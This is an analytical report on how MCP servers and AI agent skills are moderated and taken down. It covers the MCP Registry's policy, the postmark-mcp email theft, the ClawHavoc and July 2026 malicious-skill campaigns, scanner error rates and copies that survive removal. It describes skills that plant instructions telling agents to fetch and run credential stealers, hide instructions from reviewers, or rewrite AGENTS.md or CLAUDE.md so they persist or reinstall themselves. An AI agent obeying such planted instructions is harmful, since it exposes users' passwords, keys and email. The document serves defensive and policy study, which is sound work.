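Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* lists four grounds for removal: illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. Illegal content includes copyright violations and hacking tools. The malware rule applies "regardless of intentions", so it presumably also covers a demonstration by a researcher who meant no harm.

The maintainers leave up servers that are buggy, have security vulnerabilities, contain adult content or do the same thing as other servers. But submitting one server repeatedly under different names can count as spam.

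As written, these rules cover malicious servers well. They cover prohibited uses only if the use is also illegal or the server counts as a "hacking tool", a term the policy doesn't define. A server that rewrites essays to get past AI detectors would probably stay listed, although Shen and colleagues counted GPTs with that purpose as misuse in OpenAI's store.

The maintainers want to keep the registry open and leave stricter moderation to subregistries, which are aggregators that offer clients the same programming interface as the registry. At launch, they argued that users have different needs and that each client's marketplace should serve its own users. The registry is also a community project with limited capacity, and its maintainers rely largely on package registries and downstream services to examine servers in depth. They advise anyone using the data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

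People who find a malicious server should report it first to the service that hosts the package and then open an issue on the registry's GitHub page, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Publishers also appeal through GitHub.

### Whether the services downstream check servers

Leaving moderation to others works only if they moderate. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX analysed 15,465 public MCP servers and found no marketplace vetting. Some servers used expired domains, and others ran on machines that their operators had exposed to the internet through consumer tunnelling services.

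Whoever buys an expired domain could put a new server at the old address and receive requests from clients that still connect there. The new owner could also pass the registry's domain check, which tests who controls the domain now.

OX's finding suggests that the registry's maintainers can't count on marketplaces in general to do the checking left to them. The finding can't apply to every service, since Anthropic scans new connectors before listing them in its directory.

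Automated scanning may not fill the gap. *Rethinking MCP Security* (2026) collected 64,611 servers and found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of them risky, but that these warnings were unreliable. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, contrasts this with his own scanner, which puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. He argues that most scan results are guesswork based on simple rules, and that they rarely show when nobody has read the source code. An aggregator that removed everything the stricter scanners flagged would have almost nothing left to list, so somebody still has to decide which warnings matter.

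### How a removal travels

When maintainers remove a server, they set its status to "deleted". The server disappears from the registry's default list, but anyone can still read its metadata through the API. The maintainers may overwrite or erase the metadata in extreme cases, such as when the text is unlawful.

Keeping the entry helps aggregators identify what to drop. It also helps anyone who wants a prohibited-use server, because the entry still lists the package's location.

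Aggregators have to request changes from the registry. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* recommends doing this regularly but infrequently, for example once an hour. An aggregator can use the `updated_since` filter to fetch only entries that have changed, including deleted ones. The default list omits deleted servers, so an aggregator that downloads it has to compare it with its own copy to find deletions. An aggregator that only adds new entries could go on listing a deleted server indefinitely.

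The guide recommends that aggregators keep each server's status up to date, but lets them decide whether to drop deleted servers. Clients then have to refresh their own copies of the aggregator's catalogue.

| Step | Effect on someone looking for the server | Effect on someone already using it |
|---|---|---|
| The registry marks the entry "deleted" | None until an aggregator picks up the change | None |
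| An aggregator drops the listing | The server disappears from that aggregator | None |
| The client refreshes its catalogue | The server disappears from the client's search | None, unless the client's maker has built in a way to disable it |
| The package's host deletes the package | New downloads from that host fail | An installed copy keeps working |
| The operator or its hosting company shuts down a remote server | Connections fail | Connections fail |

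Nothing the registry does affects a user who is already connected. For a remote server, the effective step is to shut down the server itself.

Some clients start local servers with npx, a command that downloads an npm package if the machine doesn't already have it. Deleting the package from npm would make that command fail on a computer without a stored copy, but a computer that has one could keep running it.

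Some installations bypass the catalogues. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install deprecated servers they know from their training data, including some with serious flaws that nobody is fixing. An agent that already knows a package's name can fetch it without consulting the MCP Registry, so it may never see a warning or deletion there. Removing the package from npm would block the download, and retraining the model might stop it from suggesting the package.

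Aggregators can also preserve code that its developer has deleted. Glama's *Backing up the MCP ecosystem* (2025) reported that 325 of the server repositories in its catalogue, about 3%, had disappeared in ten months. Glama responded by committing to back up every open-source MCP project. These backups are useful when a developer abandons a harmless server, but if the server is malicious, they could leave another copy that has to be taken down.

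### How long a removal takes

The time between a server turning harmful and its listing disappearing from a client is roughly:

```
total delay = time to detect the problem
            + time to decide on removal
            + time until the aggregator polls the registry
            + time until the client refreshes its catalogue
```

In a hypothetical case, a server starts stealing data and somebody reports it 72 hours later. The maintainers take another 24 hours to confirm the report and mark the entry "deleted". The aggregator polls once an hour, as the documentation suggests, and the client refreshes its catalogue once a day. Every figure except the hourly poll is invented.

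In the worst case, the delay is 72 + 24 + 1 + 24 = 121 hours, or about five days. If the removal falls at a random point between polls and the poll at a random point between refreshes, the last two waits average half an hour and 12 hours, for a total of 108.5 hours.

Polling every minute would save less than an hour. Halving the time to detection would save 36 hours, so finding the problem sooner matters much more than copying faster. Some services already check their sources more often than the guide suggests. PolicyLayer, which publishes risk records for 32,000 servers, looks for new package versions on npm every ten minutes and on PyPI and GitHub every hour. This can help it detect suspicious updates, which accounts for more of the delay than copying does.

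The sum also holds only if every service in the chain acts. If an aggregator keeps deleted servers or a client never refreshes, the listing can stay up indefinitely. Even if they all do act, the sum covers only the time until new users stop seeing the server, not the time existing users need to hear about the problem and remove their copies.

### The 2025 question about fast takedown

In 2025, a member of the team behind NuGet and the VS Marketplace, Microsoft's service for code-editor extensions, started a thread on the registry's GitHub page titled *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*. They asked whether downstream services would have to poll the registry to learn of removals. If so, the services would need to poll often, and one that was slow to check could keep a dangerous server available after the registry had removed it. The team member also asked for a public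 log of deletions, so that services wouldn't need to download the whole list each time.

The maintainers confirmed that it would work this way. They argued that since the registry didn't host code, npm, PyPI and the container registries were responsible for deleting malicious code, though they called this view "perhaps naive". They accepted that they probably also needed a central way to remove servers. But the project had no long-term funding or staff to run one, so they hoped for an automated system or help from the community. They had no design for a deletion log but thought one would be a reasonable addition.

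Another comment in the thread suggested keeping malicious entries in the registry with a special label and letting services request recent changes. The maintainers have since built something close to this with the "deleted" status and the updated_since filter. In October 2025 they also discussed sending changes to other services automatically, through feeds or webhooks, but noted that the filter was simpler in the short term. Downstream services still have to request changes from the registry.

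In February 2026, the maintainers added the time of each status change and an optional message of up to 500 characters to explain it. The same update let publishers mark their own servers as deprecated or deleted, so the FAQ's statement that they can't unpublish a server is out of date. It also made the "deleted" label harder to interpret, because an honest developer may use it when retiring a product. To tell whether users are in danger, an aggregator needs the message, which may be missing, or some other source.

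Reporting and moderation remain fairly basic. The tasks of the Model Context Protocol working group responsible for the registry include incident response, moderation tools and community flagging. For now, people flag servers by opening GitHub issues, and the maintainers are considering AI-based spam detection and stricter limits on publishing.

### The removal of postmark-mcp

The removal of a malicious MCP server from npm in September 2025, the month the MCP Registry opened, is well documented. A developer using the name "phanpak" had uploaded a package, postmark-mcp, that copied an official tool for sending email through the company Postmark. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and hadn't published its own MCP server on npm.

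The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp contained no malicious code, so a review of the first version would have found nothing wrong. Version 1.0.16 appeared on 17 September and sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an outside address, according to The Hacker News (2025). ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports that the added code was a single line and that the stolen messages could include password-reset links and invoices. Koi Security, which discovered the theft, pointed out that an AI assistant using the tool would see only that emails were going out successfully.

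SC Media reported that Koi contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. The publisher therefore removed it, prompted by outside researchers, and neither npm nor the MCP Registry took it down. A public warning, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version came out.

ThaiCERT reported more than 1,643 downloads before the deletion. This figure doesn't measure the number of victims, because one user can download a package several times and some downloads may have been of earlier versions. Koi estimated that the package was diverting 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*.

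The deletion stopped new installations from npm, but installed copies continued to forward emails. Koi told users to remove version 1.0.16 and change any passwords or keys that the emails might have exposed. Users who missed the warning had little reason to suspect anything, since the tool still worked.

An MCP Registry listing would probably have changed little. The developer could have listed the server under their own GitHub name and passed the package check, because they controlled the npm package. After Koi reported the malicious version, the registry maintainers could have marked the entry "deleted", and an aggregator polling hourly could have dropped it at its next poll. But the malicious version had already been out for days, and stopping the installed copies would still have required users to remove them or somebody to shut down the address receiving the emails.

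## Moderation on open skill marketplaces

The MCP Registry's maintainers can only edit a catalogue. ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, also serves the files of the skills it lists, so its moderators can block downloads as well as hide listings. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, and many people connect it to their email, calendar and chat accounts. At first ClawHub let almost anyone publish, and it added most of its checks only after attackers had started using it.

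### ClawHub's first rules

In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. The rule stopped people who had lost an account from publishing through a new one the same day, but it did little against an attacker who had registered several accounts in advance.

On 2 or 3 February, OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills, according to a timeline by Secure Blink. ClawHub then automatically hid any skill that more than three users had reported. This worked without a moderator, but a malicious skill stayed up until a fourth user reported it. Four people acting together could also hide an honest competitor's skill.

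### The ClawHavoc campaign

By then the attack later named ClawHavoc was a week old. According to Secure Blink's timeline, it began when attackers uploaded at least 14 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January. By 1 February there were more than 230 malicious packages across ClawHub and GitHub.

Koi Security (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent did much of the auditing, and a Koi researcher checked every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills were disguised as tools such as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube utilities and software updaters, with instructions to install another program first. According to The Hacker News (2026), that program was Atomic Stealer, which takes saved passwords and other data from Macs. Koi found that criminals could rent it for $500 to $1,000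 a month.

On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills, detected over the previous few days. Koi gave ClawHub its full list of malicious skills for removal and kept scanning. By 16 February, Koi's total had reached 824, and ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The newly found malicious skills included fake security scanners.

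ClawHub responded to the February reports by adding VirusTotal and its own automated review, ClawScan, and blocking downloads of skills these tools flagged as malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks. On 1 June, ClawHub announced a further screening partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA.

### Why the counts disagree

VPNCentral reported a third figure for ClawHavoc, from the security company Antiy. By 5 February, researchers had tied 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. This count predates Koi's 824 by 11 days. In date order, the three figures make the attack appear to have more than tripled within days and then shrunk by a third.

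These counts measure different things. Koi's 341 is the number of malicious skills listed on ClawHub at one moment. Its 824 is cumulative, so it can include skills that ClawHub had already removed, whereas 10,700 is the number of skills listed on a single day. Dividing 824 by 10,700 gives 7.7%, but that isn't the share of listed skills that were malicious. Antiy counted malicious packages across the upload history, including those no longer available. A skill that was removed and uploaded again would presumably count twice in Antiy's total but only once in a census.

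Studies of other collections differ even more. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers skills that two aggregators had indexed from GitHub by January 2026. The security company Snyk published its count in a *Technical Report* (2026). Koc, Rivera and colleagues released ClawHub's own verdicts as of 31 May in *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (Expert Insights, 2026) gives the security company ESET's figures for the first half of the year. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (VirusTotal, 2026) contains the most recent large count, from October.

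| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Where the skills came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Everything listed on ClawHub |
| Snyk's *Technical Report* | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Agent skill marketplaces |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | GitHub, through two aggregators |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% | Latest public versions on ClawHub |
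| ESET, in Expert Insights | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% | Agent skills that ESET analysed |
| VirusTotal, October | 35,878 | 6,637 | 18.5% | Skills submitted to VirusTotal |

Much of the spread comes from how each team chose its skills and what it required as proof. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if it misbehaved when they ran it and two researchers independently judged it malicious. VirusTotal started from skills people had submitted for checking, which are more likely to be malicious than a random listing. It also counted skills whose only harmful content was written instructions, which a team looking only for malicious code would have missed. These made up 62% of its malicious total.

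None of these percentages is a good estimate of the risk to an ordinary user, because popular skills account for far more installations than obscure ones. They do show that attackers kept using the format. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported another count, which may well overlap with the earlier ones.

### ClawHub's present rules

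ClawHub now scans each skill before adding it to the catalogue. ClawScan rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious, based on the results of three scanners and ClawHub's information about the publisher and the skill's history. Koc and colleagues describe cryptographic signing as a proposed last step that ClawHub has not yet introduced.

The rules cover prohibited-use skills as well as malicious ones. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bars tools for purposes including account takeover, spam, scam outreach, fake invoices, stalking and non-consensual impersonation, but allows defensive security tools framed for authorised review. The list is much fuller than the MCP Registry's four grounds for removal, and ClawHub applies at least some of it. Koc and colleagues describe a browser-automation skill that ClawHub rated malicious because it openly promoted getting past CAPTCHAs and bot detection.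 ClawHub's "malicious" rating therefore includes some skills better described as prohibited-use.

Signed-in users can report a listing, and staff or automated checks can also start a case. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* and the usage rules describe several measures of varying severity.

| Measure | What it does | How the publisher can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation hold | Hides current listings, or makes the publisher's new ones start hidden | ClawHub reviews the case and can lift the hold |
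| Hidden listing | Removes the skill from public search and installation | The publisher fixes the problem, or a moderator restores the listing |
| Blocked download | Stops people from getting an unsafe release | The publisher uploads a corrected version under a new number |
| Removal of one version | Deletes that version permanently | An earlier safe version becomes the current one, if there is one |
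| Ban | Ends publishing access and disables the account's API tokens | The publisher can use an appeal form |

Tessl has published a copy of ClawHub's moderator instructions, which describe how to remove a single version. Removing only some versions suits a case like postmark-mcp, whose early versions were harmless. ClawHub calls a removed version "revoked", which means only that the marketplace no longer offers it.

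ClawHub handles copyright complaints separately. According to OpenClaw, rights holders can use a form without signing in, and staff review each request by hand. Reporting a dangerous skill requires signing in. This is a small obstacle for ClawHub users, but someone targeted by a scam written using a skill may never have heard of ClawHub.

ClawHub doesn't publicly disclose flaws in its own service by default. It makes an exception when a platform failure lets malicious content reach users, or when users need to take action such as changing passwords, according to OpenClaw's *Security*.

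### How skills.sh differs

Skills.sh is the address of Vercel's Agent Skills Directory, which, unlike ClawHub, lists skills whose files sit in other people's code repositories.

Security audits on skills.sh show a list of findings, a risk level and a date. One audit covers a skill for analysing suspicious files (skills.sh, 2026). The audit found that the skill runs local programs and sends data derived from the user's files to an outside service. It still rated the skill "SAFE", because looking up a file's fingerprint on VirusTotal is normal in that kind of work. A rule that automatically removed any skill that sends data to an outside service would have removed this one.

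The audit is from 19 May 2026, and a repository's owner can change the files after an audit. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers in the July 2026 campaign cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, and that Vercel removed the malicious skills.

### What happened to the skills researchers reported

Marketplaces have usually removed malicious skills once researchers reported them. Liu and colleagues reported all 157 malicious skills they found, and the two aggregators removed every one. Both aggregators mainly index public GitHub repositories, so a delisted skill may still be available there. The removals are therefore good evidence that the operators agreed the skills were malicious, but weaker evidence that the skills became hard to get.

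The 100% figure also applies only to skills that the researchers had caught. Their first scan flagged 4,287 skills, of which they couldn't confirm 4,130 as malicious. When they rechecked 413 of those by hand, 1.9% turned out to be attacks that their tests had missed, which would be roughly 80 across the whole group. On that estimate, the aggregators removed about two-thirds of the attacks among the flagged skills:

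```
confirmed, reported and removed:    157
missed (1.9% of 4,130):             about 80
share removed:                      157 / 237 = about 66%
```

The estimate is rough because it rests on about eight skills, and it is probably too high. Another 93% of the rechecked sample contained triggers that had not fired during the one-minute test, and the first scan may have missed other attacks.

Early takedowns on ClawHub were less complete. When Snyk published its report, at least eight of the 76 malicious payloads it had confirmed were still on the marketplace. VPNCentral reported that many ClawHavoc skills stayed live after takedowns began, some with thousands of downloads.

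Scanning helped but still missed some harmful skills. Unit 42 searched ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were already in use, and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Three installed software that steals data from Macs. The other two misused the agent's own abilities and did not need malware, so there was little for a malware scanner to detect. One gave financial advice that always included links earning its publisher a commission, and the other had agents pool cryptocurrency for a scheme that favoured its operator.

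OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The software company JFrog had disclosed one of the skills in March, but in mid-May it was still available for download and its ClawScan audit was still under review. A published warning evidently doesn't guarantee that moderators will act, even when it names the skill.

Unit 42 gave no total for the skills it examined, so the five it reported can't be used to calculate a miss rate. Like most research on skill security, these studies contain little about prohibited-use skills.

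### New names and new accounts

Koi's list of malicious skills includes one called "clawhub", which someone might install by mistake for ClawHub's official command-line tool. The list also has 27 variants of that name, such as "clawhub1", "clawhubb" and "clawhubcli", most with a few random characters at the end. If ClawHub banned the first listing and its exact name, the other 27 would remain, and the attackers could add another variant with a single upload.

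Acting against accounts has a wider effect than removing individual skills, because a few publishers have uploaded many of the malicious ones. Antiy counted packages from 12 accounts, and the busiest account had uploaded 57% of them. Liu and colleagues traced 54% of the malicious skills they found to one actor, who used a template to impersonate well-known brands.

ClawHub's current rules forbid publishers to create or rotate accounts to get around a ban, or to keep uploading removed content without fixing the problem. To enforce them, moderators still have to recognise a returning publisher behind a new account. On 17 May 2026, an account published two supposed assistants for users of TradingView, a financial charting site. Both asked for the same kind of extra installation as the ClawHavoc skills, a pattern that more than 300 skills in Koi's February report had followed. The server and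 the malware were different. Unit 42 found that ClawHub's audit had passed one of the two skills and given no verdict on the other.

Unit 42 didn't establish whether the same people were behind both campaigns. This makes little difference to a moderator, since banning names or accounts wouldn't have stopped the new skills, though checking for the pattern might have.

A publisher who changes a skill's name loses its download count and any links that pointed to it, and if the skill is malicious, the publisher has to attract new victims.

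### How often the scanners are wrong

ClawHub's three scanners look for different things. VirusTotal checks the files with about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. A static analyser searches code and text for risky patterns. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model, among other methods, to assess a skill's instructions and how much access it requests. Koc and colleagues published what each scanner flagged, alongside ClawHub's final rating.

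| Scanner | Skills flagged | Flagged among the 206 rated malicious | Flagged among the 41,743 rated clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 150 (72.8%) | 1,847 (4.4%) |
| Static analyser | 4,434 | 26 (12.6%) | 1,355 (3.2%) |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 14 (6.8%) | 13,633 (32.7%) |

VirusTotal did best on malicious skills, but a marketplace that relied on it alone would still have let through 56 of the 206. It would also have blocked 1,847 skills that ClawHub considered clean, or about 12 for every malicious skill it blocked. The false-alarm rate was only 4.4%, but it produced this many wrongly blocked skills because clean skills outnumber malicious ones by about 200 to one.

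Combining the scanners mechanically doesn't solve the problem. Only 468 skills were flagged by all three scanners. Blocking every skill flagged by at least one would remove 35,600 skills, more than half the marketplace, and still miss 50 of those rated malicious. ClawHub identified those 50 from other evidence, such as where the skill came from and its moderation history.

These figures measure agreement with ClawHub's rating, which can itself be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced nearly all the ratings and had access to the scanners' results, so VirusTotal's good score may partly reflect the weight the model gave to VirusTotal. The researchers also work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, whose systems they describe. They acknowledge the lack of human-checked labels and advise against treating the ratings as ground truth. SkillSpector's low score is less serious than it looks, because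 NVIDIA designed it to warn about risky access, not to identify malware.

Liu and colleagues ran each of the 4,287 flagged skills in an isolated environment with fake passwords as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157, about one in five, as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools that do sensitive work, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

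### What a false alarm costs an honest publisher

When ClawHub blocks a version as malicious because of a scan, it emails the publisher, who can download the scan results, fix the listing, raise the version number and upload it again. This is reasonable if the skill has a real fault, but if it doesn't, the publisher must either rewrite a working skill until the scanner accepts it or persuade a moderator that the scanner is wrong. Nobody can install the new version in the meantime. A hold on the account can be worse, because it may also hide skills that the publisher hasn't released yet.

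Some alarms are hard to classify as false. ClawHub rated a skill for controlling Roku devices as suspicious, although a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. The skill was genuine and its author meant no harm, but it accepted commands through Telegram without making this clear or properly restricting who could send them, so users had reason to want the warning.

ClawHub gave such warnings to 25,504 skills, or 38% of the total, by rating them suspicious. Of those, 77% had no alert from either VirusTotal or the static analyser. Koc and colleagues describe the rating as advice to review a skill before trusting it. They also cite research showing that software engineers routinely ignore or suppress warnings, and labelling more than a third of the marketplace encourages users to do the same. A suspicious rating may drive cautious users away from an honest publisher's skill without stopping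 careless users from installing it.

Human reviewers could settle many of these cases by reading the files. In most of the malicious skills that VirusTotal examined in October, the harmful instruction or code was plainly visible. Reading won't catch everything, because a skill can rely on outside instructions that its publisher can change after review. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* describes one that did.

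The volume of new skills makes manual review difficult. Between 16 February and 31 May, ClawHub grew by about 545 skills a day. At an assumed ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 91 hours a day, or about 11 people working eight-hour shifts every day. If reviewers read only the skills that ClawScan rated suspicious or malicious, four or five people could keep up, assuming the share of skills flagged stayed the same as in May. Reviewers would also need time for new versions of existing skills, which the growth figure excludes.

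## Copies that remain after a takedown

When a marketplace stops offering a skill, the copies people have already made remain. The best-documented example is a July 2026 campaign to steal passwords and keys. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives a detailed timeline of the campaign.

### The July 2026 campaign

On 2 July, someone using the GitHub name "karli-paperclip" copied the entire code repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to an account with a very similar name. The repository contained Paperclip's own skills, and copies of them, harmless at that point, appeared on skills.sh on 5 July.

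On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide that told agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched more than 100 places for passwords and keys and sent back whatever it found. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and an agent would open the guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Six of the skills were already on the marketplace's trending list that day, showing 46,600 installs between them.

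Zenity Labs came across the skills late on 1 August, three weeks after they turned malicious. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories on 2 August, within 12 hours of receiving the report.

The attacker had much less success on PyPI, where two related packages contained a similar program. Amazon's security scanner and a researcher, Kamil Mańkowski, caught the first in under two hours on 13 July, and Mańkowski caught the second within an hour on 20 July. PyPI still recorded downloads of both until 26 July, so catching a package quickly doesn't always stop downloads at once.

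More people look for malware on PyPI than on skill marketplaces, which probably explains part of the gap. The form of the attack may also explain some of it. The packages contained the stealing program itself, while the skills contained only a written instruction to fetch it, in a secondary file that the attacker added after the skills were listed.

The campaign's 1.7 million installs are the total for the whole family of skills. That total includes installs from before 11 July, and anyone who installed a harmless version then would have kept it unless they later updated. Vercel counts installs rather than people, so someone who installed several of the skills is counted several times. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the attacker robbed.

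### Copies in installed folders and projects

TechRadar reported that people who had installed the skills would not be safe until they removed them by hand. Some copies are more dangerous than others. The July skills had to download the stealing program from the attacker's server, so a company can largely disarm any copies on its network by blocking the server's address. A skill that explains how to write phishing emails does not depend on a server, so blocking an address would not disarm it.

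Developers also keep skills in their project repositories, so anyone who downloads a project gets its skills too. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) compared skills in public projects with those listed on skills.sh. It identified 2,462 software-engineering skills that matched a listing, and three-quarters of these were almost exact copies when they entered the project. More than half (53%) had not changed since. For 40.2% of those unchanged skills, the publisher had updated the original but the project still had the old version.

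*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used the dated history of GitHub repositories to reconstruct how 2.2 million copies of skills had spread. Only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit to their source. Earlier research on copied code files found that between 47% and 84% took up security fixes. The 20.9% figure is approximate because the method often credits a large catalogue instead of the repository a copy came from. In 1,534 cases where an installer had recorded the true source, the method identified it only 26.7% of the time.

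Both studies measured edits, not takedowns, so they don't show how many people delete their copy when the original disappears. But people who don't notice changes to a skill are also unlikely to notice its removal.

People also make copies from copies. One skill, "web-design-guidelines", reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copying. Seddik found that a new skill reaches few of its eventual adopters in its first week. A takedown in the first few days could therefore prevent most copying between repositories, but the malicious skills in July had three weeks to spread.

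A small number of repositories supply almost all the copies, so moderators could sensibly start there. Seddik estimated that reviewing the 100 repositories most likely to be copied from, and removing their high-risk skills, would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of such skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars (GitHub's version of likes). Even a perfect choice of 100 repositories would have prevented only about a quarter, because roughly half of the later adoptions involved new skills. "High-risk" refers to what a skill can do, and many such skills are harmless.

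### Exact and altered duplicates

*GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3.8 million SKILL.md files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026 and found that 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection.

Two folders with identical SKILL.md files can contain different scripts. A marketplace that searched only for copies of a malicious skill's SKILL.md could therefore flag a harmless folder. In the July campaign, for example, the harmful instructions were in the setup guide.

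People also alter the skills they copy. For *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026), Zhu, Guo and colleagues built a program that compares skills' metadata, instructions and code separately. Of the 137,470 skills they analysed, 66.8% had at least one exact or altered copy, and 95.3% of the matching pairs had different authors. The program found 81,427 redundant entries, but a search for exact duplicates found only 20,016, about a quarter of that number.

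In one pair, an author had copied a skill for testing websites for a common security flaw and moved its 26 code blocks into separate files. The copy's main file shared no code with the original, although the original author's name was still in the metadata. A moderator searching main files for the original code would have missed this copy.

Zhu and colleagues also searched for skills related to 938 skills that contained security-relevant code. They found 6,376 others, of which 2,676 contained the same kind of code. Moderators could use a similar search after removing a malicious skill, but they would still have to check the results, because a related skill may not share the dangerous part.

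Attackers make some of these duplicates deliberately. Snyk's *Technical Report* notes that they republish the same malicious skill under new names and new authors.

### How GitHub treats forks

A fork is a copy of a repository that GitHub keeps linked to the original. GitHub used to disable all of a repository's forks automatically when it disabled the original after a copyright complaint under the DMCA, a US law. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* announced an end to this in 2014, because forks can differ significantly from the original.

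GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* tells copyright owners to investigate and list each fork they want GitHub to disable. GitHub makes two exceptions. If people are actively forking a repository and the owner lists every existing fork, GitHub also acts against any forks that appear before it processes the complaint. If the original and its forks number more than 100, GitHub may disable them all if the owner has reviewed a representative number and states that all or most infringe to the same extent.

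A takedown of a whole network can go badly, as it did after Anthropic leaked its own code. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source, and people copied it across GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic sent copyright complaints, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories.

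PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one of the repositories GitHub disabled was a fork belonging to a developer, Theo, who had only edited a skill in it. The fork contained none of the leaked code. Anthropic later reduced the takedown to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. That is about 1% of the repositories GitHub had disabled.

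Disabling the whole fork network is faster than listing forks one by one, but it can take down honest people's work, including forks whose owners have already deleted the harmful file. Listing forks individually avoids this, but any fork left off the list stays online.

These rules also apply only to copyright complaints, which someone robbed by a malicious skill usually can't make. GitHub can remove malware without a copyright complaint, as it did in August. Zenity Labs doesn't say whether GitHub also looked for forks of the malicious repositories.

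Taking down every fork would probably leave most duplicate skills online. Destefanis and colleagues used GitHub's code search, which includes a fork only if it has more stars than the original, so most of the identical files they found were probably in separate repositories that GitHub doesn't link to the source.

### Aggregators, archives and backups

After a host removes a repository, an aggregator can keep offering the skill's files only if it stored its own copy rather than just a link.

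Gao and colleagues tried to download 19,830 skills listed on Skills.sh in March 2026 and couldn't get 1,367 of them because the repositories were deleted or private. Each of those 1,367 skills had at least 20 recorded installs, so people may well have had copies that the marketplace could no longer supply. There is no reason to think that most of these skills were harmful.

Researchers keep large collections of skills too. Destefanis and colleagues put the text of nearly 1.9 million distinct SKILL.md files and many of the accompanying files on the research archive Zenodo and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. If GitHub removes one of those skills, its text will still be in the archive. For its *Technical Report*, Snyk searched a historical copy of ClawHub, and *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories.

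These collections are useful for testing scanners and investigating attacks. Few people would install a skill from one by accident, so the risk from malicious skills is small. The risk from prohibited-use skills is greater, because someone who wants one may search an archive for it.

A user who deletes a skill may bring it back later by restoring an old backup of their project or home folder.

### What a malicious skill leaves behind

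Deleting a malicious skill's folder may not undo what the skill has done. Of the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench*, 607 included instructions for the user or agent to install something else first. Deleting the skill's folder does not remove anything installed outside it.

A skill can also change the files that hold an agent's standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which many agents read whenever they start. Li and colleagues point out that an agent cannot tell whether the user or a skill wrote an entry in these files. A malicious entry can therefore affect sessions that don't use the skill, including sessions after the skill is removed.

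Some skills already exploit this. *MalSkillBench* describes an attack in which using a skill once makes every later session download and run the attacker's code. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes a skill that told the agent to rewrite its own instructions so that it would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it. Another skill replaced Claude's built-in tool for creating skills with a copycat without telling the user.

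Settings files carry a similar risk, because a skill could use them to approve dangerous actions in advance. Li and colleagues cite two flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed, that harmful settings could exploit. One let a repository's settings run commands before Claude Code asked the user whether to trust the repository. The other could send the user's login tokens to an attacker's server.

Stolen passwords also remain useful to the thief after the skill is removed. Zenity Labs told users to treat a machine as compromised if the malicious program had run on it. It also told them to replace any passwords and keys the program could have read, unless they were sure it hadn't run.

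### Skills that no marketplace ever listed

Many skills have no marketplace listing to take down. Gao and colleagues examined 23,199 skills in 5,876 public projects, and 76% matched nothing in their collection from skills.sh. That figure probably overstates the share that people or agents wrote locally, because the researchers would have missed heavily edited copies, skills from other marketplaces, and listings with fewer than 20 installs.

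Agents write some of these skills themselves. It is unknown how many, and Destefanis and colleagues list this as a question for future research. Their data would give only a partial answer because it covers public repositories, not skills that exist only on private machines.

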